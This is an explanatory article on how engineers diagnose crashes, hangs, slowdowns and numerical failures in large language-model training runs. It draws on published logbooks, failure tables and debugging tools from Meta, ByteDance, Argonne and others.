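# How engineers diagnose new failures in large AI training runs, and what they would need to take over from AI agents

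## How a large training run works and how it fails

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the program repeatedly predicts text, compares its predictions with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its next predictions. A training run is one such process from first step to last, including restarts, and a big one uses thousands of chips for weeks. Glenn Lockwood infers from the figures for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 model that pretraining (the long first phase, on general text) took 510 hours on 8,192 GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of this work. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later phase, reinforcement learning, that ran on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks.

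Machines on that scale break, and so does the code that coordinates them. The engineers in charge have seen most of these failures before and have a response ready. Occasionally a failure is new to them, and someone has to work out the cause while the chips sit idle or, worse, keep training a damaged model.

### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models and training code, puts the usual batch at 4 to 60 million tokens in its book-length tutorial, *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained on 14 trillion tokens with batches at the upper end of that range, or roughly 230,000 steps.

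In the forward pass, the model reads the batch and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The training loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical p of about 13.5%, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%. The loss should fall quickly at first and then very slowly.

For each weight, the backward pass computes how steeply the loss would change if that weight changed. Together these numbers form the gradient, and engineers plot its overall size, the gradient norm, next to the loss.

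The optimizer turns the gradient into a change to the weights. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its recent gradients and v for their squares, and moves the weight by about η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate. Because of the division, a weight whose gradient stays at 0.001 moves about as far per step as one whose gradient stays at 1, roughly η in both cases. The update norm, which is the overall size of the change to the weights, can therefore behave differently from the gradient norm, so it is useful to log both.

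The job also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and of the optimizer's averages. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives intervals of 30 minutes or 100 steps as examples. After a failure, the job restarts from a checkpoint and repeats the steps that followed it. Going back to an earlier checkpoint and training again from there is called a rollback. Lockwood estimates that restarts in the Microsoft run took 14 hours, during which the job computed nothing, and that the repeated steps took another 6.5 hours.

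### Splitting the work over thousands of chips

A large model does not fit on one chip. Hugging Face calculates that the weights, gradients and Adam optimizer's averages take 16 bytes per weight in a common setup, so a model with 405 billion weights needs 6,480 gigabytes of memory before it processes any text. An Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes. Engineers therefore divide the work among many chips, usually in several ways at once.

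Data parallelism copies the model and gives each copy a different part of the batch. The copies average their gradients so they all make the same update and stay identical. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer across chips, and each chip multiplies its own piece. The chips have to combine partial results several times per layer, which requires so much communication that engineers normally keep the group inside one machine of eight GPUs. Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to different chips. The first chips hold the first few layers and pass their output to the chips that hold the next few.

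*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) lists the layouts of several published runs, including Meta's Llama 3 405B. In that run, eight GPUs shared each layer, sixteen of these groups in sequence held the whole model, and 128 copies of the model processed different text, for a total of 16,384 GPUs. Training runs can also use sharding, where each copy stores only a slice of the optimizer's averages and fetches the rest when needed, and expert parallelism, for models that send each token through only a few of many alternative sub-networks.

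Each process in such a job is called a rank and usually drives one chip. A collective is a communication step that every rank in a group must take part in. The most common is the all-reduce, which the copies of the model use to average their gradients. For example, if three ranks hold the numbers 1, 2 and 3 before an all-reduce that sums them, all three hold 6 afterwards.

A collective cannot finish until every rank has joined. In a short Hugging Face code example, three ranks sleep for zero, one and two seconds and then meet at a barrier, a collective that only waits for every rank to arrive. All three pass the barrier after 2.00 seconds, including the one that did not sleep. If the third rank had crashed before reaching the barrier, the other two would still be waiting.

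Real jobs limit the wait with a watchdog, a timer inside the training software that kills the process when a collective takes too long. In the tests of *FailBench (2026)*, which compares methods of recovering from failures, the limit was 600 seconds, and the watchdog killed the process so abruptly that the recovery code had no time to log anything. On 16,384 GPUs, ten minutes of waiting uses about 2,700 GPU-hours, and other setups wait for 30 minutes or an hour. The timeout is also a poor guide to which rank caused the problem because, as Wang points out, the first rank to report it may be a healthy one that was waiting for a peer.

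Collectives spread wrong numbers as well as delays. If one rank contributes a bad gradient, every rank receives the same bad sum, and engineers can't tell from the sum which rank introduced the error.

### Number formats

Chips store each number in a fixed number of bits. The exponent bits set the range, meaning how large or small the number can be, and the mantissa bits set the precision. FP32 uses 32 bits and has a wide range and high precision. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits each. FP16 has 10 mantissa bits but cannot represent numbers above 65,504, while BF16 has the full range of FP32 but only 7 mantissa bits.

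Both 16-bit formats can lose small additions. If you repeatedly add 1 to itself in FP16, the total sticks at 2,048, because the next number the format can hold is 2,050 and 2,049 rounds back down. In BF16 it sticks at 256. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, repeats a second-hand story that a bug of this kind, in the sums that ranks exchange, hampered the original training of GPT-4. Whether or not the story is true, this rounding explains why a typical run multiplies in BF16 but keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32, where small updates do not get rounded away.

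### What the engineer sees

A crash is the easiest failure to notice. A process ends, usually with an error message or exit code that engineers can start from. Wan and colleagues call a failure explicit when the message leads to the faulty machine, and most of the incidents in their records are explicit.

In a hang, the job stops making progress without exiting, and it writes no more logs until the watchdog fires. *Mycroft (2025)*, which presents a tool for tracing collectives, describes two simple cases. In one, a rank with a broken GPU had launched no collective, while its peers had launched theirs and were waiting for it. In the other, one process was stuck loading data, and the rest had stopped at various later points in the step.

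A slowdown resembles a hang, except that the job keeps running. One slow rank, or straggler, delays every collective it belongs to, which slows the whole job. Gu, Sun and colleagues (*CCL-D*, 2026) traced about 82% of the slow cases in their production clusters to ranks that reached a collective late because of slow computation, slow data loading or a chip throttling from overheating. The network alone accounted for 11%. Engineers track slowdowns using MFU, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful model arithmetic.

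The remaining symptoms are invalid values in the run's calculations. Computers have a special value, "not a number" or NaN, for results with no meaning, such as zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes a NaN is a NaN, so a single all-reduce can spread it to every rank, and the next update writes it into the weights. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora (2026)* describes "soft" failures on the Aurora supercomputer, in which a machine keeps running but produces NaNs. If they aren't caught, the NaNs are saved in the checkpoints too, and there may be no clean copy to restore. The Aurora software checks the loss and gradients of each rank separately, and if it finds a NaN, it stops the run and swaps in a spare machine.

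A loss spike is a sudden rise in the training loss, which may or may not recover. The run continues through a spike, so someone has to decide whether to intervene. ByteDance's system treats a fivefold jump in the loss or the gradient norm as a sign of a fault.

In the last kind of failure, the loss falls, the chips stay busy and no alarm goes off, but the model is worse than it should be. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a subtle bug in the tensor-parallel code used to train SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion weights. The team restarted that run after a trillion tokens.

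### One symptom, several causes

One symptom can have several causes. Wan and colleagues list bad data, a bug in the code and a faulty chip as possible sources of a NaN loss.

Bad data, a programming error and faulty hardware can each turn the loss into NaN ("not a number"), and all three look the same on the dashboard. If a damaged document leaves a batch with no tokens to predict, the average loss is zero divided by zero, which is NaN. A programmer might also compute an exponential in FP16 without first scaling the input down. The exponential of 12 is about 163,000, which is over the format's limit, so the chip records infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. A defective circuit can also return a wrong value without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption.

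Engineers tell these causes apart with a discriminating test, one whose result depends on which cause is the real one. For example, they can run the same batch on other machines. If the NaN appears again, they suspect the data or the code, but if it appears only on the original machines, they suspect a chip. Running an older version of the code on the same batch can then help show whether the code or the data is at fault.

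ByteDance has automated a similar sequence. When a NaN loss appears, the system first runs standard tests of the GPUs and the network. If they pass, every machine performs one training step of a small reference model on a fixed input, and the system removes any machine whose answer is not bit-for-bit identical. If all the answers match, it restarts the job in case the fault was temporary. Next, it undoes recent code changes. Finally, it replays the job on subsets of the machines to find a faulty one. This order makes sense for getting thousands of GPUs running again, but none of the steps, as Wan and colleagues describe them, examines the text in the batch.

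Crashes and hangs are like NaNs in this respect. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, the same team counted 62 illegal memory accesses, a common kind of crash, and attributed 41 to user code and 21 to infrastructure. They attributed 21 of 26 hangs to infrastructure. Gu and colleagues, studying other clusters and using other categories, found that 59% of hangs came from ranks issuing mismatched communication operations and only 29% from hardware faults. An engineer's hunch about the likely cause, formed on one cluster, may be wrong on another.

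### Routine and novel failures

A routine failure has a symptom with a known cause and a known response. ByteDance's system evicts a machine immediately if its GPU becomes unavailable or its disk fails. For network alerts, it waits for repeated alerts, such as two within five minutes, because an unstable link often recovers by itself. These rules mean that engineers don't have to work through such cases as they happen.

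A novel failure is one that no existing rule or alarm identifies, so somebody has to work out its cause. Whether a failure is novel depends on the team and the date. A machine that keeps running but outputs NaNs presumably puzzled someone once, and on Aurora a check now catches it. A novel failure can also be hard to tell from a routine one, because it can have the same symptom. If a restart happens to clear a hang, the run continues and the cause stays unknown, possibly until the next hang.

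Jens Rasmussen's 1983 paper *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* draws a related distinction between three levels of behaviour. Rasmussen worked at a Danish atomic research laboratory, where he had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians debugged electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly and without conscious attention. For example, an engineer glances at a loss curve and recognises ordinary jitter, but could hardly explain how she knows. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule or procedure that the person can usually state, such as excluding a machine that produces a NaN and restarting from the last clean checkpoint. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no known rule applies. The person sets an explicit goal, works from a mental model of how the system functions, and tries out plans in thought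 or in practice. An engineer facing a slow, unexplained rise in the loss might reason that a faulty chip would spoil the sums only when its own rank contributed, and devise a rerun without that rank. Rasmussen thought that the levels interact, and that the line between skill and rule depends on training and attention.

He also thought moving up to the third level was hard, partly because people keep looking for a rule that doesn't exist. He cited the testimony to Congress of operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partially melted down in 1979. One of them, Frederick, explained that he had interpreted a gauge using the emergency procedure. That procedure was based on accidents the designers had anticipated, and this was not one of them. His colleague Faust said that no procedure had been written for it, and that "we were still trying to determine which procedure to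 go by."

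## The public records, and how many failures still need a person

Any estimate of how often a person still has to work out the cause of a failure must start from the daily logs, accounts written after the run and tables of interruptions that teams publish. Nobody publishes a count of the failures that had no established procedure for handling them.

### What teams publish

The fullest record is a daily logbook. Meta released one for OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights that it trained in late 2021 on 992 GPUs. The engineers on call wrote its 114 pages during the run. BigScience, an open research collaboration, kept a similar public chronicle for BLOOM, a model of about the same size that trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Engineers write these entries before they know the answer, so wrong guesses and failed fixes stay in. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports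 that the team switched to a simpler optimizer to deal with an unstable loss, then switched back when progress stalled. Both logbooks are old, and there are few others. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, mentions that earlier teams released complete logbooks only "on rare occasions".

*Production Pre-Training at Scale*, a talk from Argonne National Laboratory (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026), gives the clock times for one hang on the Aurora supercomputer. On 23 May 2026 the job logged step 37 at 21:06:41 and then wrote nothing more, not even an error. After 30 minutes of silence a timer killed it. The log didn't show which machine was at fault, so the recovery script replaced the one that hosted rank 0, without evidence against it, and restarted the job two seconds later. The job then ran to step 296, when its time slot ended. Foreman and colleagues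 give no cause for the hang. Published accounts rarely include cases like this, where the run recovered but nobody learned why it had hung.

Teams write retrospectives later, when they know how things turned out. Hugging Face wrote one about SmolLM3, and the open Marin project wrote one about its model with 32 billion weights. Retrospectives are often the best place to learn how a symptom connects to its cause. They are less reliable on the order of events, because a writer who already knows the cause tends to leave out the wrong guesses. In the same Argonne talk, two bugs that did not stop the run appear under the headings "symptom", "cause" and "fix". This format explains the bugs clearly but doesn't show how many days the team spent investigating other possible causes.

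Technical reports on finished models sometimes include a table of failures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) sorts every unexpected interruption in 54 days of training by component, including routine failures that a retrospective would leave out. Its table gives each cause one line, such as "Faulty GPU", and doesn't explain how each cause was established. The table also covers only jobs that stopped, so a run that kept going while learning badly would not appear. Some of the arithmetic is also wrong. The table attributes 30.1% of interruptions to faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. Microsoft AI's report on MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) lists the hours lost to each kind of problem but not the number of incidents.

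Operators of large clusters publish studies that pool many jobs. Wan and colleagues covered 778,135 jobs over three months at ByteDance. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) covered 4 million jobs over 11 months on two Meta clusters. Samples this large are good for measuring failure rates, but most of the jobs are very different from a large training run. On the larger Meta cluster, more than 40% used a single GPU. The studies may also present a product or system. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster in Korea, evaluates automatic retries in Lablup's own software.

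All these records favour solved cases, since there is little to write about a failure nobody explained. The companies with the strongest closed models also publish few logs, and some of what becomes public is hearsay, like the story about GPT-4's sums. The records therefore probably understate how many failures stay unexplained, and I see no way to estimate by how much.

### Counting interruptions

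Hardware failures forced the OPT team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. The run needed 124 machines at a time, each with eight GPUs. Because the replacements far outnumbered the manual restarts, Zhang and colleagues estimated that there were also 70 or more automatic restarts.

By 2024 the jobs were much larger. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs. It had planned 47 of them, for things like firmware upgrades and dataset changes. The other 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

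The newest comparable figures are also Meta's. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is about nine interruptions a day, or one every 2.6 hours. On the same basis, Llama 3 had 3.8 and OPT about 14. Each server now causes fewer interruptions than in the 2024 Llama 3 run, but the newer job has twice as many servers and stops slightly more often.

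Comparisons between organisations are less reliable. Wang cites a cluster of roughly 10,000 GPUs that recorded 100 to 230 critical failures a week, or 11 to 26 per 1,000 servers per day. That is at least five times Meta's figure, but much of the gap could come from differences in what each operator counts as a failure. The rate also varies within a single company. Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day on one research cluster and 2.3 on another with the same basic design. The first cluster's monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5.

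This matters for predictions about larger jobs. Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate at 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes. Scaling up their own rate of 2.3 gives one every 50 minutes, while the research cluster's rate of 6.5 gives one every 17.7 minutes, so the 18-minute figure may come from that older measurement. They call the figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. If it is production data, each server in the larger job failed almost three times as often as the 2.3 rate predicts, and the number of machines alone doesn't explain the extra failures.

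### How many needed a person

Three of the 419 unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training (0.7%) needed "significant manual intervention", and automation handled the rest. For OPT, about a third of restarts were manual (35 of roughly 105).

| Record | GPUs in the job | Unplanned stops | Handled by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (OPT-175B) | 992 | about 105 restarts for hardware in two months | at least 35 (about 33%) |
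| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3 "significant" cases (0.7%) |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | 678 | no count |
| Lablup | 480 | 21 recoveries in 73 days | 17 (81%) |

The first two rows count how often people intervened, so the fall from a third to under 1% doesn't measure a change in novel failures. When the OPT engineers restarted by hand, they paused the run, ran a series of diagnostic tests, removed the machines that failed and resumed from the last checkpoint. In Rasmussen's terms this is rule-based work, and ByteDance's software now does much the same thing. Most of the 35 restarts were probably for routine failures whose handling nobody had automated yet. The Llama 3 figure, by contrast, may be too low. Meta does not explain what made an intervention "significant" or what happened in the three cases, and a person may have spent an hour on others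 that Meta didn't count.

A run can also recover automatically without anyone understanding the failure. The Argonne hang would count as a success for automation. Meta lists seven of Llama 3's interruptions as "Unknown", with only a watchdog timeout given as the cause. On the two research clusters, many failures were labelled only as a machine that had stopped responding. Judging by the rates that Kokolis and colleagues plot, these made up about a third of hardware failures on one cluster and about two thirds on the other.

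On Lablup's cluster, which was training a 102-billion-parameter model on 60 machines, people carried out 17 of the 21 recoveries, a useful corrective to the Llama 3 number. The software made 12 series of automatic retries, and four of them restarted training. Lablup compares this 33% success rate with the 12.5% of manually started sessions that reached training, and concludes that automation did 2.7 times better. But Lablup acknowledges that a series can include many attempts. Four successes in 61 individual retries is about 7%, which is worse than the manual rate. The retries did speed up recovery at night and on weekends. Median downtime was 1.9 hours for automatic recoveries and 3.3 hours for manual ones, one of which took 53 hours.

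The failed retries show the limits of a fixed rule. In one series, 30 retries in a row failed after 25 hours of good training. Another time, nobody renewed the GPU licences after technicians replaced some hardware. The machines could not rejoin the pool, so the job could not get the 60 machines it needed and retries failed for hours. Kokolis and colleagues saw a job on 1,024 GPUs restart 35 times after a machine failure, pushing other jobs off the cluster 548 times.

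Salpekar and colleagues do not count manual interventions in the 32,000-GPU job, but they identify numerical errors and silent data corruption as the main exception to automation. These caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, which often needed investigation by hand and which engineers traced to seven machines. The share of failures that needs a person could therefore be around 5% counting each interruption, or around 1% counting each machine as one fault among several hundred interruptions. I expect the share on a mature Meta cluster to fall in that range, but it may be very different on a newer or smaller cluster.

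Excluding restarts that engineers chose to make, about 13% of the incidents in ByteDance's data were hangs, slowdowns or NaNs, which usually don't show clearly which machine is faulty. Software resolves many of these too, so 13% is a rough upper figure for the share that might need a person if less of the work were automated.

### Where the diagnostic time goes

A small share of incidents can still take up most of the diagnosis time. When an error message identifies the machine, ByteDance's engineers locate it in 2 to 15 minutes. One hang took them more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. One case of silent data corruption took over eight hours of stress tests, longer than 32 of the 15-minute cases combined, because the error depended on the type of data and did not recur reliably. Wang cites a similar spread from Minder, another ByteDance system. Finding a faulty machine by hand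 took a little over half an hour on average, and sometimes days.

In Meta's 2026 figures, each of the seven machines that caused the numerical errors took between several hours and several days to find. As a rough calculation, if each took 24 hours, and automation located the cause of each of the other 641 interruptions in five minutes, the seven investigations would total 168 hours and the rest 53. The interruptions caused by those seven machines, 5.5% of the total, would then account for about three quarters of the diagnostic time. If each investigation took four hours, the share would drop to about a third. If we count only people's time, the investigations account for nearly all of it, because nobody was working on the routine cases.

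The calculation uses invented durations because no team publishes the real ones. Meta gives a range of durations for the numerical cases and none for the three Llama 3 interventions. Microsoft reports 51 hours of overhead on its 8,192-GPU run, of which 18 came from reduced speed and 20.5 from downtime and repeated steps. It does not break down the other 12 or so. These hours measure cluster time, so if an engineer spent a week investigating a slowdown while the run continued, the total would include only the time lost to reduced speed. None of the records gives the number of people who worked on a failure or the time they spent on unsuccessful investigations.

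### Whether new kinds of failure keep appearing

Teams do get rid of old failures. Salpekar and colleagues write that faulty GPU computation fell from the top cause of interruptions to the fourth after engineers fixed particular faults and removed faulty chips sooner. Comparing their table with Llama 3's shows what took its place.

| Cause | Llama 3 405B (419 interruptions) | 32,000-GPU job (678 interruptions) |
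|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
| Devices on the PCIe bus, which links parts inside a server | not listed | 122 (18.0%) |
| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) |
| Collective timeout | 7 (1.7%) | 61 (9.0%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%), with other numerical errors |
| Solid-state drive | 3 (0.7%) | 30 (4.4%) |

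The jobs differ in size and length, so the percentages are more informative than the counts. Part of the rise in drive failures came from a bug in the drives' firmware (their built-in software) that switched them to read-only mode. The cause was new, but the failure was routine for the engineer on call, because automation could detect the resulting input and output errors and the affected servers came out of the job without a special investigation. Someone still had to find the firmware bug, but thousands of GPUs did not sit idle in the meantime.

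Kokolis and colleagues come closest to measuring how often failures get past existing checks. Their chart marks eight new health checks over 11 months, or about one every six weeks, and they explain that a new check usually followed an anecdotal report of a failure that no existing check covered. This rate is a crude measure because some failures never lead to a check, but it is the only published rate of its kind among these records. The researchers also warn that the recorded failure rate tends to jump after a new check is added, because the check reveals a problem that was already there. Some failures that look new in any table may therefore have been occurring before anyone checked for them.

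The main source of failures on their larger cluster changed over the same period. In late 2023 it was a driver bug, which engineers fixed. In spring 2024 it was file storage problems that a new check had exposed, and in early summer it was a burst of network faults from a few machines.

In May 2026, Dwarkesh asked an unnamed practitioner whether training runs fail in perhaps five ways, so that a laboratory that had dealt with all five would have little further trouble, or whether each new scale brings its own problems. The practitioner expected new problems, and pointed out how many different things can go wrong in the numerics alone. This is one person's opinion at second hand, but two other cases give firmer evidence for it. Lablup's cluster had a storage bottleneck that appeared at 60 machines but not in tests on two to four, and the five organisations involved had to combine their monitoring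 data to diagnose it. At Argonne, two optimizers that worked on smaller models both diverged at 80 billion weights. Foreman and colleagues list the reason as an open question. It could be a limit of the algorithms or a side effect of low-precision arithmetic.

Microsoft's run is the best evidence for the other side. It was larger than the team's earlier runs but still spent 90% of its time on useful training. The loss spiked several times early on and recovered by itself, and nobody skipped a batch or changed the training configuration during the run. By then the team had worked through five generations of the model, four on the same type of hardware, which suggests that practice on a stable system makes surprises rarer. Even so, Microsoft AI describes the remaining causes of lost time, such as gradual slowdowns, as harder to remove than the crashes it dealt with first.

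I think the practitioner is right about the field as a whole, though Microsoft's experience holds for a single well-rehearsed run. Surprises become rarer while the hardware, code and scale stay the same, but in most places these soon change. Wan and colleagues at ByteDance counted 9,582 restarts in three months that engineers made on purpose to change code or data, 17% of all incidents. When a job failed right after one of these restarts, they found it hard to tell whether the cause was the new code or a machine that had gone bad in the meantime.

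## Finding the cause of a crash, a hang or a slowdown

When a job hangs, the first evidence is usually a timeout message, which usually comes from a healthy rank. PyTorch, the open-source library that much training code builds on, places a marker before and after every collective on the GPU. Its watchdog checks whether the GPU has reached the second marker within the time limit. A rank that never joined the collective has no markers for it, so only the ranks that joined can time out. The message also lists the function calls in progress at the time of the timeout. But according to PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, a March 2026 article by Meta engineers, those are the watchdog's own calls and give no information about the training code.

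A crash message can also point to the wrong line of code. The CPU queues work for the GPU without waiting for it to finish, so the error from a failed GPU operation may appear several lines later. Engineers can use the CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING setting to make the CPU wait for each operation, so that the error points to the right line. The BLOOM team left this setting on for its whole run and saw no slowdown, although in theory it slows the job down.

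### From the timeout to the cause

*Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts* (Liu, Wu and Thakore, 2026) describes a procedure that Meta has handed to an AI agent, though an engineer can follow it by hand. (NCCL is Nvidia's library for collectives.) The goal is to find the earliest point where the ranks stopped doing the same thing. In the paper's example, ranks are stuck at three different places. The version below adds a cause.

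Suppose 16 ranks each hold a full copy of a small model. Each step runs two collectives, an odd-numbered one that averages the loss and an even-numbered one that averages the gradients. Near the end of the run the job hangs, and rank 3 reports a timeout in collective 811.

The engineer starts by matching up records from all ranks. Timestamps from different machines are hard to compare, so she uses the sequence numbers that each rank assigns to its collectives. Collective 811, for example, should be the same operation on every rank. She then groups the ranks by the last collective each one reached.

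| Ranks | Last collective queued | What the CPU is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and twelve others | 812 | waiting for the GPU to finish the step |
| 4 and 5 | 811 | reading the averaged loss, to write it to a log |
| 9 | 810 | waiting to save the final checkpoint |

The earliest disagreement in the record is at collective 811. Every rank completed 810, but rank 9 never joined 811, and the other fifteen are waiting for it. Ranks 4 and 5 look suspicious because they are one operation behind the other thirteen, but they are only waiting to read the averaged loss, which isn't available until 811 finishes. The other thirteen don't read the loss, so they queued one more operation before they stopped.

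Next, the engineer looks for the code or machine that caused the disagreement. Rank 9 has left the training loop because it ran out of text one batch before the others. She reads the data-loading code and finds that it skips damaged batches, and that each rank does so independently. Rank 9 skipped one at step 120 and went straight to its next batch, so its next two collectives took the numbers that the skipped batch's collectives would have had. The sizes matched, so the averages went through without an error and rank 9 stayed one batch ahead for 286 steps. The alarm therefore came long after the mistake, and the collective numbers alone would never have led her back to step 120.

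Last, she confirms the explanation with a small probe. Liu and colleagues recommend adding two or three targeted checks rather than logging everything, such as a step counter on each rank or an assertion that all ranks made the same decision. She could have every rank compare its batch number with the others before the loss is averaged. If she is right, a rerun with the same damaged batch will stop at step 120 instead of step 406. She can then fix the bug by making the ranks decide together, so that either all of them skip a batch or none does.

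### What Flight Recorder adds

PyTorch's Flight Recorder tool collects the evidence for the early steps. On each rank, it keeps a list of recent collectives, with the type and size of each, the function calls that led to it, and whether the CPU had queued it and the GPU had started or finished it. When one rank times out, a signal sent over a separate network channel makes all the others save their lists, because the rank at fault often doesn't time out itself. At Meta, nearly every timeout now produces a complete set of lists, and a companion program aligns them and prints the mismatches.

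The kind of mismatch narrows down the cause:

| What the lists show | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| A rank never queued the collective | Its CPU is stuck or took another path through the code | The function calls in progress on that rank |
| A rank queued it, but its GPU never started it | An earlier GPU operation hung | Whether the same GPU has failed in unrelated jobs |
| Ranks queued different operations | The code branched differently | The condition at the branch |
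| Same operation, different sizes or number formats | Wrong arguments | How each rank computed them |
| Every rank started and none finished | The network | Records of links and ports |

In all four of the training systems that the Meta engineers examined, more than 60% of timeouts began on the CPU side. Network and hardware faults accounted for 20% to 30%. ByteDance's engineers, by contrast, attributed most hangs on large jobs to infrastructure. The results may differ partly because the two companies classify faults differently. Meta's definition would make a process stuck reading from a broken file store a CPU-side problem, while ByteDance's would make it an infrastructure problem. Another possible reason is that three of Meta's four systems train recommendation models, not language models.

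A longer time limit does not help when a rank has taken a wrong branch, but it would let the job continue when ranks are still compiling code at the current limit. The Meta engineers describe both the compilation delays and ranks that are out of step, and they warn against relying on a longer limit because almost all timeouts come from the latter. With a longer limit, the job would also wait longer whenever a real hang occurs.

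In one of their cases, a recommendation model hung in an all-to-all, a collective in which every rank sends a different piece of data to every other rank. Some ranks were running a version that splits the data evenly, and others a version that splits it unevenly. The engineers first assumed that one call had produced both versions, and couldn't work out why. The recorded function calls then showed two separate all-to-alls, one after the other. Wrong input sizes had let some ranks finish the first early and move on to the second while the rest were still waiting in the first.

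Flight Recorder shows how the ranks differ but not why, so someone still has to read the code. In the summary of a talk at its @Scale conference, Meta estimates that even experts can spend hours on one incident, and that non-experts may never find the cause. The lists also have a fixed length, so new entries can overwrite the evidence of an early mismatch. They don't include what each CPU was doing when the timeout occurred.

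To find where a hung job is stuck, engineers use py-spy, a program that prints the function calls in progress in a Python process. *Diagnosing Hangings and Deadlocks in Multi-Node Multi-GPU Python Programs* gives commands for running it on every process of a job at once. In one of its examples, the main thread is stuck in a broadcast (a collective operation that copies one rank's data to the others) inside the function that totals the loss. The training code in that example is Megatron-DeepSpeed, which the BLOOM team also used. The team had an hourly script that checked whether its job was running or in the queue, but the script could not detect a hang because a hung job still counts as running.

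### Removing machines before anyone knows the cause

MegaScale, a system ByteDance's engineers described in 2024, collected regular "alive" signals from each machine and measured the network traffic between machines. A hung job stops sending data, so a sudden drop in traffic revealed the hang well before any timeout. But operators urgently need to know which machines to replace. Wan and colleagues explain that MegaScale could not identify the machine responsible, so a person had to investigate.

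ByteRobust, the 2025 successor that Wan and colleagues built, automates that search. If traffic stays at zero for ten minutes, it captures the function calls in progress on every machine and groups the machines whose calls are identical. It treats the largest group as healthy and looks for what the remaining machines have in common. Usually they belong to the same pipeline, a chain of machines that together hold one copy of the model.

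In ByteRobust's example, a job on 16 machines hangs during the backward pass. Machines 0 to 11 have finished the pass and are combining gradients. Machines 12 and 13 are waiting to receive data, machine 14 is waiting to send, and machine 15 has stalled in a collective. An engineer would probably suspect machine 15 and want to test it. ByteRobust replaces machines 12 to 15, because they form one pipeline, and restarts the job.

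For slowdowns, it takes five snapshots of the same kind, ten seconds apart, and removes the group with the most outliers across all five. It uses several snapshots because a healthy machine might look like an outlier in just one.

The drawback is that most of the removed machines are healthy. In a 9,600-GPU job, a pipeline occupied about eight machines, of which one or two were typically faulty. In one case, a job hung while evaluating the model, and ByteRobust removed a pipeline of six machines. Several days of stress tests then found defective GPU cores in two of them. If the tests took three days, the four healthy machines lost about 2,300 GPU-hours. A 9,600-GPU job wastes that much in under 15 minutes when idle, so removing the whole pipeline is clearly better than leaving the job idle while engineers diagnose the fault by hand.

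Removing a whole pipeline of machines requires spares and some planning. BLOOM had 32 spare GPUs for the 384 in use, or about 8%, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. In a test with 1,024 machines, ByteRobust kept only four on standby, about 0.4%, a number Wan and colleagues derived from the failure rate of single machines. Removing a pipeline of eight would use up all four, and the job would have to wait for four more to start. ByteRobust also backs up each rank's checkpoint data on a machine outside that rank's own groups, because removing a pipeline could otherwise remove both copies.

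Wan and colleagues report that two production jobs on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of their time on productive training. The system resolved 49 hangs and slowdowns in those jobs, 24 by removing a group of machines and 25 by undoing a recent code change. Undoing code changes accounted for about half of the fixes, so removing machines shouldn't be treated as a diagnosis. If new code causes a hang, the replacement machines will hang too. A restart alone might also have fixed some of the 24, since it fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs. Wan and colleagues don't report how many of the 24 groups contained a faulty machine.

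Diagnostic tools can also cause problems. ByteDance's engineers traced one slowdown to an Nvidia test program that had removed a limit on the GPUs' clock frequency, after which the GPUs ran slower.

### Comparing ranks that do the same work

SCOUT, which Wang released in August 2026, is stricter and compares only ranks that hold the same part of the model and process different text. Ranks at different stages of a pipeline do different work, so a difference between them may be normal. In Llama 3's layout, SCOUT could have compared each rank with 127 others.

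For hangs, each rank has a small observer process that runs on the CPU and communicates over its own channel, so it keeps working when the training process is stuck. Before a rank enters a collective, it records its position and a short fingerprint of the operation. If the job hangs, the observers compare these records. If a rank's record differs from those of a strict majority of its peers, that rank has probably taken a different path through the code, and the job can restart on the same machines once someone has fixed the error. If all the records match, the likely cause is the network or a device, and hardware tests come next. This comparison can prevent healthy machines from being replaced unnecessarily.

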